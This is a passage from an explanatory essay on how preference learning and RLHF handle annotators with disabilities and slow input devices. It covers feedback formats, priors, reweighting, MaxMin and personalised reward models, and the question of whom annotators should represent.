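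The study also did not compare the robot behaviours that the three formats produced because, as Shankar and colleagues explain, the pairwise sessions ended too early to give complete models. So free language was easier than exhaustive comparison, but the study does not show whether it taught the robot more than a four-minute questionnaire did.

The biggest limitation for this topic is that everyone in the study could speak or type. For someone who writes by scanning, a 73-word comment takes 43 minutes at the average speed, and the longest comment takes over two hours. If the questionnaire asked about three settings in each of seven parts of the task, with three levels per setting, the same person would need only 21 selections, or about 42 seconds of scanning at one second per step, plus reading time.

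### Information and effort

The number of possible answers limits how much one answer can convey. With n equally likely answers, the limit is log₂(n) bits. Four clips have 24 possible orders, so ranking them conveys up to log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits. Recovering the same ranking takes at least five yes-or-no answers.

The table below applies this to a single switch. It assumes that the screen highlights one option per second and that the user ranks clips by choosing the best, then the next best, then the third.

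| Format | Most it can convey | Presses | Average scanning time | Clips to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 1 bit | 1 | 1.5 s | 2 |
| Comparison with an "about equal" option | 1.6 bits | 1 | 2 s | 2 |
| Best of four | 2 bits | 1 | 2.5 s | 4 |
| Ranking of four | 4.6 bits | 3 | 6 s | 4 |
| Slider with 21 positions | 4.4 bits | 1 | 11 s | 2 |
| 73-word comment | No simple limit | About 880 | About 43 min | 1 |

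Watching the clips takes far longer than answering, except when the answer is a comment. If each clip lasts 20 seconds, ranking four clips takes about 86 seconds in total, while five separate comparisons take nearly three and a half minutes. So ranking looks like a good format for someone who tires quickly, provided they can remember all four clips.

The interface can easily cancel this advantage. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024), people clicked on three robot behaviours to watch them, dragged all three into order and pressed a submit button. A switch user would need about ten selections: three to watch, two for each drag and one to submit. If the clips played automatically and the user picked the best and then the next best, two selections would be enough.

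The slider looks even better in the table, but only because the table assumes that people place it exactly where they mean to. Wilde and colleagues model the slider's position, ψ, as

ψ = (r(A) − r(B)) / (α · δ)

and cut it off at 1 and −1, the two ends of the slider. Here δ is the largest gap in score between any two behaviours for that person, and α is the fraction of that gap at which they push the slider all the way. Random error then shifts the position. For their user studies, Wilde and colleagues set the typical size of this error at 0.35. With that much error, and if preferences of every strength were equally common, a slider answer would carry about 0.9 bits instead of 4.4. A plain choice with the same error would carry about 0.55.

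So the slider should still do better than choices, but by much less than the table suggests, and the experiments fit this. After 20 questions in simulation, the match between learned and true preferences was 0.77 with choices and 0.86 with sliders, where 1 is perfect. In the two user studies, with 18 and 14 people, slider answers let the robot predict people's later answers better. But people didn't rate the resulting robot behaviour significantly higher, and they found the slider slightly harder than choosing with an "about equal" button.

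Because the learner estimates α for each person, it can adapt to a user with limited movement who never pushes the slider very far. But the formula uses the same α in both directions, so a user who can push farther left than right will appear to have stronger preferences for whatever is on the left.

### Pairs that are easy to tell apart

A robot can also keep the format and choose better pairs. Suppose it has to learn how fast to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. It could split the possibilities in half by asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show that a question can be ideal in theory but impossible to answer. The paper also proves that a popular rule for choosing questions gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical clips.

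Their alternative is to choose the pair with the most information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | preferences)

The first term is how unsure the robot is about what the user will choose. The second is how unsure the user would be, averaged over all the preferences they might have. Suppose that, by the robot's estimate, the woman in the kitchen is equally likely to prefer fast or slow. With two nearly identical speeds, both terms are 1 bit, so the question provides no information. With two very different speeds, she might pick the one that suits her 95 percent of the time. The second term then falls to 0.29 bits, and the question provides 0.71 bits.

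Bıyık and colleagues tried this with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by the new rule and 15 by the old one, in mixed order. People found the new questions easier in all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, the researchers also compared the learned behaviours, and people preferred those learned from the easier questions. Bıyık later reported an improvement in data efficiency of about tenfold over the methods of the time.

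A pair of options that is easy to choose between helps with indecision but not with a faulty device. If the woman's breath tube flips a fifth of her answers, the question that otherwise provides 0.71 bits of information provides only 0.22. Engineers would still have to correct for the device's errors.

In the same paper, the robot stops asking when no remaining question would bring at least a minimum amount of information, which might be set to reflect the time a question takes. This spares people pointless questions, but it could also exclude people who struggle to answer. Suppose a developer sets the minimum at 0.3 bits. The system will ask a mouse user the 0.71-bit question. But an answer with a 20 percent chance of being flipped can never carry more than 0.28 bits, so the system would stop before asking the woman anything. If the developer also raised the minimum to reflect her effort,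 which seems considerate, she would need an even better device to be asked anything.

Informative questions can also discourage users. The robot learns most from options it currently scores as equal, and *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the true scores of such options end up near zero as the robot's estimate improves. The user keeps seeing mediocre behaviour and concludes that the robot isn't learning. Another method draws new options from around the current best guess and moves towards whatever the user ranks highest. Its options improve, but they look too similar to rank reliably. The 2024 study combined the two methods by drawing many options from around the best guess and showing those that differed most.

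Fourteen people taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make gestures. They ranked the combined method best overall and were more likely to say the robot had changed because of them. The method scored 5.5 out of 8 for ease of use, compared with 5.1 for purely informative questions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The participants were aged 19 to 32, and the paper doesn't describe any of them as disabled, despite its title.

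A search whose options improve as it goes would help users who have to stop early. The study's interface let people save their favourite behaviour so far. After five rounds, the robot's model of a user may still be poor, but the robot could use the saved behaviour instead.

All of these experiments involved robots, but the principle also applies to chatbots. Two long replies that differ by a few words take a screen-reader user as long to hear as two that differ in substance, and the model learns much less from the comparison. Choosing pairs with clearer differences would make better use of the answers a tired annotator can give, but an annotator using a mouse could still give four times as many.

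Bıyık describes another format that might suit switch users especially well. After showing a behaviour, the system asks whether the user would like more or less of something, such as speed. Answering takes one press instead of a typed sentence, but each answer still concerns one named aspect of the behaviour, which is part of the advantage of free language. A menu with entries like "too fast", "too close" and "fine" would also let the user choose the topic. However, the menu would have to include whatever bothers her, and a designer who doesn't share her disability may not think of it.

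### Learning without asking

Asking people nothing demands the least of them. If a robot could learn from what they do anyway, teaching it would take no extra effort.

Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people make pizzas with a robot arm that passed them the ingredients. People could press a button to approve or disapprove of the robot's actions. The robot also learned from what people did themselves, assuming that someone who puts the cheese on before the sauce wants the ingredients delivered in that order. It treated each action a person took as accepted and every other action available to them at that moment as rejected.

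In simulation, combining the buttons with people's actions cut the error to 0.15, from about 0.25 with either alone. With 21 real participants, the errors were much larger: 0.85 for both together, 0.91 for actions alone and 1.01 for buttons alone. The overall effect of feedback type wasn't statistically significant, and Candon and colleagues advise caution. In simulation, errors also grew when the robot had a wrong estimate of how reliably people's actions followed their preferences. The researchers tried to limit this problem in the study by estimating each participant's reliability from a practice pizza.

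Every participant had normal or corrected vision and hearing, and the study didn't test people with limited movement, whom the method could misread. Some of the simulated and real preferences concerned how many ingredients should be on the shared workspace at once. A person who can't reach far enough to put a container back will leave it where it is. The robot will treat returning it as an option they rejected and infer that they like a crowded table. Estimating their reliability from a practice pizza wouldn't fix this, because they would leave the container there every time, which looks like a firm preference.

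Many assistive robots would also have little user behaviour to learn from. The woman in the kitchen needs a robot because she can't do the task herself, so she won't be adding toppings while it works.

To fill this gap safely with signals from faces and voices, engineers would first have to learn what each user's expressions mean, which would again require asking questions. Shankar and colleagues suggest that a future system could detect expressions of discomfort in people whose speech is hard to recognise. But some of the conditions that slur speech also weaken the face, and cerebral palsy can cause movements that a system might misclassify as a grimace. A system trained on other people's faces could therefore miss real discomfort in one user and constantly report it by mistake in another.

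Research on these signals has mostly not involved the people who might need them. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) screened 199 records for *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and found 20 studies that tested learning from feedback with real people and measured effects on both the person and the robot. The methods ranged from buttons and speech to cameras and brain signals. About half of the studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and even in the large ones, the participants didn't represent the robots' intended users. Only one of the 20 studies measured whether people felt safe.

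Coroiu and colleagues then ran their own experiment on whether to prompt people for feedback or let them start it themselves. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates beside a robot and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether it kept enough distance. Some answered prompts after every third crate, while others opened the feedback menu whenever they liked.

| | Prompted | On the user's initiative |
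|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of positive answers | 93% | 78% |

The workload was about the same in both groups, but the answers people volunteered matched their later reports of how safe they had felt much more closely than prompted answers did. Prompted answers may have been less accurate because the prompts appeared just after the robot finished a delivery, when people were inclined to be positive.

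That is encouraging for people who can give only a few answers, since five well-timed answers seem to work better than nine badly timed ones. But volunteering an answer takes an extra step, and the user has to take it soon after the robot comes too close. Someone who scans through a menu to reach the feedback button may get there too late or not bother. The researchers excluded four people who gave no feedback, which is reasonable in an experiment. A robot in someone's home would have to handle such silence somehow, and it should not treat it as satisfaction.

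### When assumptions fill the gaps

Whatever the format, a robot that gets fewer answers relies more on its initial assumptions. Under Bayes' rule, each answer adjusts the robot's starting probabilities, called the prior, so the prior matters less as answers accumulate.

Suppose again that 90 percent of earlier users liked the fast approach, and the robot uses that as its prior for a woman who prefers the slow one. She picks the slow approach 73 percent of the time. The table shows the probability the robot assigns to her preferring the slow approach if her answers split in exactly the expected proportions.

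| Answers | No flips | Device flips 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 53% | 20% |
| 10 | 92% | 35% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 72% |
| 41 | Over 99% | 99% |

If the device records her answers correctly, five are enough to outweigh the robot's assumption that she wants what the majority wants. If it sometimes flips them, she needs about 14, even though the robot knows the flip rate and allows for it. Forty-one answers would be more than enough if they were all about this one setting. Spread evenly over three settings in each of seven parts of a task, they come to about two per setting, and the robot would go on treating her like the majority nearly everywhere.

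A neutral prior avoids this bias, but people whose tastes are common then have to answer more questions. An engineer could also build the prior from people with similar needs, if enough of them had given answers. Where almost everyone agrees, for instance that the robot shouldn't hit the wheelchair, a strong prior saves effort and does no harm.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes a prior that is confident about some aspects of a task and uncertain about others. The user first demonstrates the task, such as carrying a mug of coffee. The robot then infers which aspects the user controlled carefully (say, distance from a laptop) and which they neglected (say, distance from a person). It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about the person, and treats objects such as an apple as irrelevant. It then focuses its questions on the neglected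 aspects and tells the user which ones to attend to. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8 percent when the robot asked few questions. In a user study, the new prior and the explanations of what to attend to each improved learning.

Asking easier questions could help someone whose joystick makes the arm's height hard to control, because erratic heights would leave the robot unsure which height the person wants. If the joystick instead holds the arm at one height, the robot may mistake that constant height for a deliberate choice.

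The larger risk is that the system ignores something that matters to the user. A language model estimates which features are irrelevant from a description of the task, and it might classify the robot's distance from a wall socket as irrelevant even though the user's ventilator is plugged in there. Once the robot has asked her to attend to its distance from people, the system treats her answer as depending only on that distance. If she rejects a clip because the arm passes too near the socket, the robot will draw a false conclusion about how near to people she wants it to move.

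Letting users give feedback in their own words has the same problem. The shortest comment in the study by Shankar and colleagues was four words long, and from it the system had to produce complete rules for speed, distance and notifications. Most of those rules must have come from default settings, the person's diagnosis and the language model's general knowledge, which is close to the model answering for the person. The therapists wanted more of this, and marked the system down for not adjusting settings based on a diagnosis before the user said anything. That might save a user some effort, but two people with the same spinal cord injury can want different things from a robot.

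The written reasons make these assumptions easier to catch because they show the evidence behind each rule. An engineer could separate the rules based on the user's own words from those based on her diagnosis, and ask her to confirm only those based on her diagnosis. She could answer a question like "Should the robot always approach slowly?" with one press, without watching any videos.

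## The case for changing how answers are weighted

A switch user can answer "Should the robot always approach slowly?" with one press, but she will still take longer and tire sooner than someone with a mouse. Better devices and easier questions narrow the gap in feedback but don't close it. People who favour reweighting assume some gap will remain and want the learning rule to compensate for it. Developers can change how much each answer counts when they fit the model, without asking more questions.

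### Equal weight for each person or group

The simplest change is to give every person the same total weight and split it among their answers. If person i gives n_i answers, the computer minimises

total penalty = Σ_i (1/n_i) × (sum of the penalties for person i's answers)

To give groups equal weight instead, the developer divides by the number of answers from the whole group.

In the running example, group A gives 153 answers about the robot's approach speed and group B gives 41. Giving the groups equal weight means counting each of B's answers 153/41 = 3.73 times. B's 7.5 answers for the fast approach then count as 27.9, while A's still count as 111.9. The fast approach gets 139.8 of the 306 weighted answers, or 45.7 percent, and the fitted difference is −0.17. The slow approach wins again, by the same margin as when both groups gave 100 answers.

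The weights add no information, though. Half of the result now rests on 41 answers, so a few chance answers from B matter more. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted answers that would give about the same precision:

effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

= (153 × 1 + 41 × 3.73)² / (153 × 1² + 41 × 3.73²)

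= 306² / 724 = 129

So the 194 answers have an effective size of about 129. By chance alone, the fast approach would still win about one time in nine. When two groups have equal weight, the effective size is always less than four times the smaller group's count. If B had given only five answers, each would count 30.6 times, and the 158 answers would have an effective size of about 19.

Statisticians often cap weights to limit this loss. A cap of 2 would keep more precision here, but the fast approach would win with 54 percent.

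Reweighting also magnifies device errors. If B's device flips a fifth of its answers, about 8 of the 41 are wrong, and after reweighting those 8 count as about 31 answers. The share for fast rises to 52 percent, so fast wins. An engineer who knows the flip rate can also correct for it, which brings the expected share back to 45.7 percent. But the typical random error is then about 6 points, so fast would still win about one time in four.

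Weighting people equally and weighting groups equally give very different results when one group is small. In a pool of 1,000 annotators with ten switch users, equal weight per person gives the switch users 1 percent of the influence. Equal weight per group gives them half if the developer recognises only two groups, so each switch user has 99 times the influence of anyone else. Dividing the switch users into those who can speak and those who can't would raise their share to two thirds. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, warn that equal weighting depends on how developers draw the groups. They also point out that different aims call for different weights. Population shares suit an estimate of what the public wants, while protecting a minority may justify other weights. Giving ten people half the influence over a chatbot's tone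 would be hard to defend, but it seems reasonable when the question is how well its replies work with a switch.

### Minimum quotas

A quota deals with the imbalance earlier, while the developer is still collecting answers. Collection continues until

n_g ≥ q for every group g

where n_g is the number of answers from group g and q is the minimum. In the example, the slow approach wins if B gives at least 73 answers for every 100 from A, so B would need about 112 to set against A's 153. That's 71 more answers, or 52 minutes at the pace of the kitchen study.

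Those answers would add information, which reweighting can't do. But unless the developer recruits more people like B's members, the extra work falls on those who find giving feedback hardest. The developer could also balance the groups by discarding most of A's answers, but keeping 41 from each leaves only 82, which is worse than the 129 that reweighting achieves.

### People who gave no answers

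Reweighting can't help a group that is entirely absent, as Wu and Bodhwani note. More often only part of a group is missing, and then reweighting works only if the members who answered resemble those who didn't. Suppose a developer defines a group as "people with motor impairments", and the respondents include typists with arthritis but nobody with locked-in syndrome, because people with that condition couldn't use the website. Counting each typist 3.73 times gives the group its proper weight, but the typists' preferences now stand in for those of people who can move only their eyes.

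Answers can also be missing for particular questions. If everyone sees 153 different comparisons in the same order and B's members stop after 41, the other 112 have no answers from B to reweight. Shuffling the order separately for each person mostly avoids this.

### Why strong preferences can still lose

Even if everyone has equal weight, pooled training takes little account of how strongly people feel. With unlimited data, it ranks options by their Borda count, or average win rate, as *Distributional Preference Learning* proves. With m options, the Borda count of option a is

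BC(a) = (1/m) × Σ_b P(a over b)

where P(a over b) is the share of answers that choose a over b.

Suppose four people score the fast approach 1 point above the slow one, and a fifth, who is frightened of it, scores it 6 points below. The average difference is (4 − 6)/5, or −0.4, so the slow approach is better on average. But each of the four picks fast 73 percent of the time, and the fifth picks slow 99.8 percent of the time, so fast wins with 58.5 percent of the answers. Doubling the fifth person's fear would barely change that share, because they already pick slow almost every time.

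*Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who need the grant to pay for college.

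The Borda count can also favour an option that nobody strongly wants. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, describe three equally common types of reader:

| Type of reader | Short summary | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

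The medium summary has the lowest average, but it beats each of the others 50.3 percent of the time, so pooled training ranks it first.

The winner can even depend on which other options the developer includes. In another of their examples, two replies compete for first place, and which one wins changes when a third reply's share of the sampled options rises from 2 to 4 percent. Shirali and colleagues tested how common this is with 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the ranking for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136. The effect remains even with unlimited data.

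### What the learner needs to know about annotators

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a single model serving everyone has a well-defined goal only if it maximises a weighted average of people's scores. The reason is that adding 10 to all of one person's scores changes none of that person's choices, so it shouldn't change which option is best overall. With a weighted average it doesn't, because every option gains the same amount. Shirali and colleagues treat equal weights as the natural choice but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

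They also prove that nobody can learn from anonymous answers which option has the highest average. In the frightened person's example, 58.5 percent of answers favor the fast approach, but the same percentage would appear if five people all mildly preferred it, by 0.34 points each. The average difference is −0.4 in the first case and +0.34 in the second, yet the anonymous records look identical.

Linking just two answers to the same person helps reveal disagreement. In the group with one frightened member, someone asked the same question twice would pick "fast" both times 43 percent of the time on average, because those choices come almost entirely from the same four people. In the group that agrees, it would be 34 percent. Shirali and colleagues use such linked answers to estimate how much people disagree, then adjust the training for it. The adjustment is approximate, but in a small simulation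 it moved the model's behaviour closer to the best average. However, if the frightened person's device flips a fifth of their answers, the estimated disagreement falls by about half.

If one person from each group answers every comparison, the average difference can be calculated exactly using only the comparisons on which everyone agrees. In the example with groups A and B, both pick fast 0.731 × 0.182 = 13.3 percent of the time, and both pick slow 0.269 × 0.818 = 22.0 percent of the time. The log of the ratio is −0.50, and dividing by the number of groups, two, gives −0.25, the exact average of their true differences. Ordinary pooling gave −0.17.

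This method discards the other 65 percent of comparisons, including answers that took B's members a lot of effort. With more groups, unanimous comparisons become even rarer. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, this waste is unavoidable for any exact method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model. In a test with simulated annotators who liked long, short or medium-length text, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent. However, the researchers could question the simulated annotators repeatedly until they agreed, which nobody could do with a person who answers through a breath tube.

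Their more practical suggestion is to train a separate reward model for each group and average the scores. This uses every answer, but it still needs device correction. With a fifth of B's answers flipped, B's fitted difference shrinks from −1.5 to −0.8. The average with A's +1 becomes +0.1, so the robot comes in fast.

### MaxMin training

An average can still leave one group badly off. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, introduced a method that instead improves the result for whichever group is doing worst:

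maximise over models: min over groups g of (average score from g's reward model) − penalty for drifting from the original model

At each training step, the computer finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score. The lowest-scoring group can change from one step to the next.

The method works without anyone stating their group. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their answers, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. But it needs enough reliable answers from each person. If someone from group B gives five answers about the two approach speeds, those answers have about a 5 percent chance of looking more like group A's. If their device flips a fifth of the answers, the chance rises to about 18 percent.

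To measure the damage that ordinary training does, Chakraborty and colleagues first had GPT-4 simulate annotators with two opposing sets of preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70 percent of the second group's choices. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, this fell to 42 percent, which is worse than guessing. They then trained language models and had GPT-4 judge how often the second group would prefer the trained models' replies to the original model's.

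| Training | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 10:1 mix | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| One reward model, 1:1 mix | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| MaxMin | 60% | 56% | 56% |

MaxMin did best each time, but balancing the data alone produced most of the improvement on the second and third datasets. A quota might therefore achieve much of the same benefit more simply. The test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

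MaxMin also fails the test that Shirali and colleagues set. If A scores the fast approach 1 and the slow one 0, while B scores them 0 and 1.5, the lowest score is 0 either way. Adding 1 to both of B's scores changes none of B's choices, but fast now wins because its lowest score is 1. Adding 1 to both of A's scores instead makes slow win. A developer therefore has to decide what counts as equally well off before identifying the worst-off group, and comparisons between answers can't determine that. One option is to set every group's score for the original model's replies to zero and measure improvements from there.

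A small group's reward model is also likely to be the least accurate. If it scores every answer too low, MaxMin training will keep optimizing for a group that may already be satisfied.

### Separate and personalised reward models

Groups A and B wouldn't have to compromise if the robot could approach each person at the speed they liked. A chatbot can also adapt to its user, so the developer can train a reward model that varies by user.

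Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a short list of numbers, z, that describes the user's tastes. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A over B, given z) = exp(r(A, z)) / (exp(r(A, z)) + exp(r(B, z)))

One part of the system estimates z from a few of the user's answers, and another uses z to score behaviour. Training rewards accurate predictions of the user's other answers and penalises values of z far from the usual range unless there is good evidence for them. The only extra information the system needs is which answers came from the same person.

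Two simulated users, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty, disagreed on some comparisons. On those, an ordinary reward model was right about half the time, while the personalised model was right about 75 percent of the time after seeing a few answers. With four types of user, the personalised model's accuracy was only 61 percent. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number it needed.

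Poddar and colleagues also flipped some of the answers that described the user. The personalised model still beat the earlier methods when a quarter of the answers were flipped, and longer sets of answers made it more resistant to errors. That's encouraging for someone whose device flips a fifth of her answers. When half were flipped, which left the answers with no information, the model did no better than the ordinary one. But the researchers flipped answers only after training, so the test doesn't cover a model that learned from faulty devices.

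Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, instead describe each user as a blend of K typical users, or prototypes:

user i = w_i1 × prototype 1 + … + w_iK × prototype K

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The system learns the prototypes from everyone, so a new user's answers only have to determine the weights. One test used a dataset of summaries in which most people preferred long summaries and a minority preferred short ones. Ten answers were enough to predict new users' choices with 92 percent accuracy, compared with about 55 percent for earlier methods. But this was an easy test because it involved only two prototypes and a preference about length.

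Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails for new users who fall outside the range of the prototypes. If one prototype has the robot stop half a metre away and the other has it stop a metre away, no blend of the two can represent a woman who needs it to stop a metre and a half away to protect her ventilator. More answers from her won't help unless the developer adds a prototype. This problem is most likely to affect people whose needs were missing from the original data.

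Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, don't need to know who gave which answer. They train several reward models, each with a weight α_j, so that for every pair of options

sum of the α_j of the models that prefer A ≈ share of annotators who prefer A

If 61.5 percent of answers favour the fast approach, reward models with 61.5 percent of the weight should favour it too. The remaining models would favour the slow approach, and a developer could let users choose the model that suits them. On four public datasets, two to four reward models together matched the annotators' split better than any single model could. The method needs several people's judgements of the same pair, which many datasets don't have.

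It also reproduces any imbalance among the annotators. If switch users make up 1 percent of the pool, leaving them out changes the share for any pair by at most one percentage point, or 0.0001 in the squared error that the method minimises. The paper shows how to guard against extreme views by removing reward models that differ too often from the population, but a model of someone with rare needs could look extreme by the same measure.

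Personalised models also have an advantage for assistive robots. An engineer could learn common patterns from many users, then use the woman's few answers to find which patterns fit her, instead of learning her preferences from scratch.

### What changed with real ratings

Most of these experiments used simulated people or preferences that the researchers constructed. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. On a typical quality, people disagreed about 85 percent of the replies.

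The researchers then trained seven language models on different groups' ratings, using equal numbers from each group, and had another language model score the results. Training on women's ratings gave less toxic replies than training on men's (by 0.035). Replies were more emotionally aware after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives' (by 0.049), and on White participants' ratings than on Black participants' (by 0.046). In each case, the group whose ratings produced the better-scoring model had judged the original replies more harshly, so stricter raters may have taught the models a higher standard.

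Choices about scales and disagreement had larger effects:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings, agree or disagree only | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each reply | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies with full agreement | −0.039 |

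Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53 percent more than using the majority vote. Some of that difference could come from having more data, since each reply had about three ratings. But averaging, which also leaves one rating per reply, did nearly as well as keeping them all, so majority voting seems to discard useful information. Using only the replies on which all raters agreed gave poor results, but this is less informative because so few replies qualified.

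The advantage of the five-point scale may not carry over to people who answer by scanning. If scanning takes one second per option, choosing among five options takes three seconds on average, compared with 1.5 seconds for two. The researchers measured whether replies became less toxic by one shared standard, which doesn't show whether each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings.

### Who has to disclose a disability

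Ali and colleagues compared people by gender, politics and ethnicity, but not by disability. The other experiments on these methods don't report results for disabled users either. So there's good evidence that ordinary training can override a minority, but only indirect evidence that any of these methods would help someone with a breath tube.

Testing or using group weights requires knowing who belongs to each group, but many disabled crowdworkers don't disclose their condition. Weighting each person equally requires only an account number, and MaxMin and the personalised models can work from the pattern of someone's answers. The autocomplete study by Hashimoto and colleagues needed neither, because it gave extra weight to any text the model predicted badly, regardless of who wrote it. Applying this method to preference comparisons could backfire, because an accurate model predicts flipped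 answers badly, so training would give extra weight to the device's mistakes.

A developer could ask about input devices instead of diagnoses. The answers would give engineers the information they need to correct for device errors, and people could provide them for a single session without leaving a permanent medical record. But saying "I use a sip-and-puff tube" reveals almost as much as naming the injury, so people would still need a good reason to trust whoever was asking.

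## The case that annotators need not represent users

Sceptics say annotators' own preferences don't matter, because annotators apply a standard, much as exam markers do. A school wants markers who follow the marking scheme accurately, whether or not they resemble the pupils. On this view, asking annotators about their input devices would be pointless, and an unrepresentative pool is a fault only if it makes the annotation worse.

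OpenAI's InstructGPT team wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the instructions, answered annotators' questions about hard cases in a chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time.

A written standard may also serve minorities better than a vote does. If the instructions tell annotators to mark down tables in replies to people who use screen readers, the rule protects those users even if none of them are annotators. In a pooled vote, sighted annotators who like tables would outnumber them.

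### Three jobs an annotator might have

Whether this argument works depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possibilities. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can then overrule them freely. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what the public thinks. Or they may have authority, like a small legislature, so that their decisions give the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree.

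Coyne doesn't discuss disability or input devices, so the last column of this table goes beyond the paper.

| Annotators' role | Who should annotate, according to Coyne | What an inaccessible feedback channel would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Little for the model, though disabled people lose paid work |
| Give evidence about a fact | A varied group with relevant knowledge | Facts that only some users notice |
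| Give evidence about public preferences | A pool that mirrors the population | A biased poll, though only slightly biased if the missing group is small |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | The pool's claim to represent everyone |

Coyne considers worries about representation misplaced if annotators only extend the designers' judgment. A bad device could still lead the team to reject a good annotator. Someone who would agree with the designers 90 percent of the time, but whose device flips a fifth of their answers, will appear to agree only 74 percent of the time, just below OpenAI's cutoff. But the team can hire someone else who judges the same way. Coyne allows that designers may themselves want to track something external, such as whether a reply works for the people who receive it. They should then choose annotators who can judge that.

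On questions of fact, Coyne makes much the same case for variety as González Barman and colleagues, adding that often only the people affected can foresee how a decision will harm them. Whether a reply makes sense when read aloud is a question of fact, and someone who uses a screen reader every day is well placed to judge it. A few such people might be enough, though more are needed if their devices are unreliable. If each person judges correctly 90 percent of the time and a device flips a fifth of their answers, a majority vote needs seven people to be right about 92 percent of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent.

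A developer who only wants an accurate poll of public preferences has much less reason to fix the feedback channel, because leaving out a group as small as switch users barely changes the result. That developer could reasonably spend the money elsewhere.

That reasoning fails if annotators have authority. A polling station at the top of a flight of stairs is unfair to people who can't climb them, even if their votes wouldn't have changed the result. Coyne adds that minorities may deserve some influence even when they would normally be too few to get it.

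Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role question by question. Annotators should give factual evidence on whether a medication dose is correct, and evidence of community standards on whether quoting an offensive lyric is acceptable. The public should have authority over whether a chatbot takes a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Designers can decide the tone, partly because the company owns the product. But leaving tone to designers seems too hasty, because it is partly a question of fact. Screen readers commonly read emojis out by name, so a cheerful style can be tedious to listen to.

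The sceptical view also requires developers to be candid. A company can't advertise that its model reflects the public's values and then defend an unrepresentative pool of annotators by saying that they just follow instructions. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch "misattribution" and warns that it can make designers look less responsible for harm than they are.

### Leanings that come from the language model

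Changing the annotators may also change the reward model less than expected, because developers usually build it from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They posed 54 variations of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. They compared the scores of words that experts had linked to "agency" (individual goals, such as success) or "communion" (relationships, such as love).

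On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The differences were medium-sized. In an earlier test of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based one gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to versions of "Love". The underlying language models showed the same split before reward-model training.

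Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases, using the same data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early and then levelled off about a third of the way through. Reducing it substantially seemed to take 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that didn't close the gap with models built on a third family, Qwen. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's training method deliberately preserved part of the original language model.

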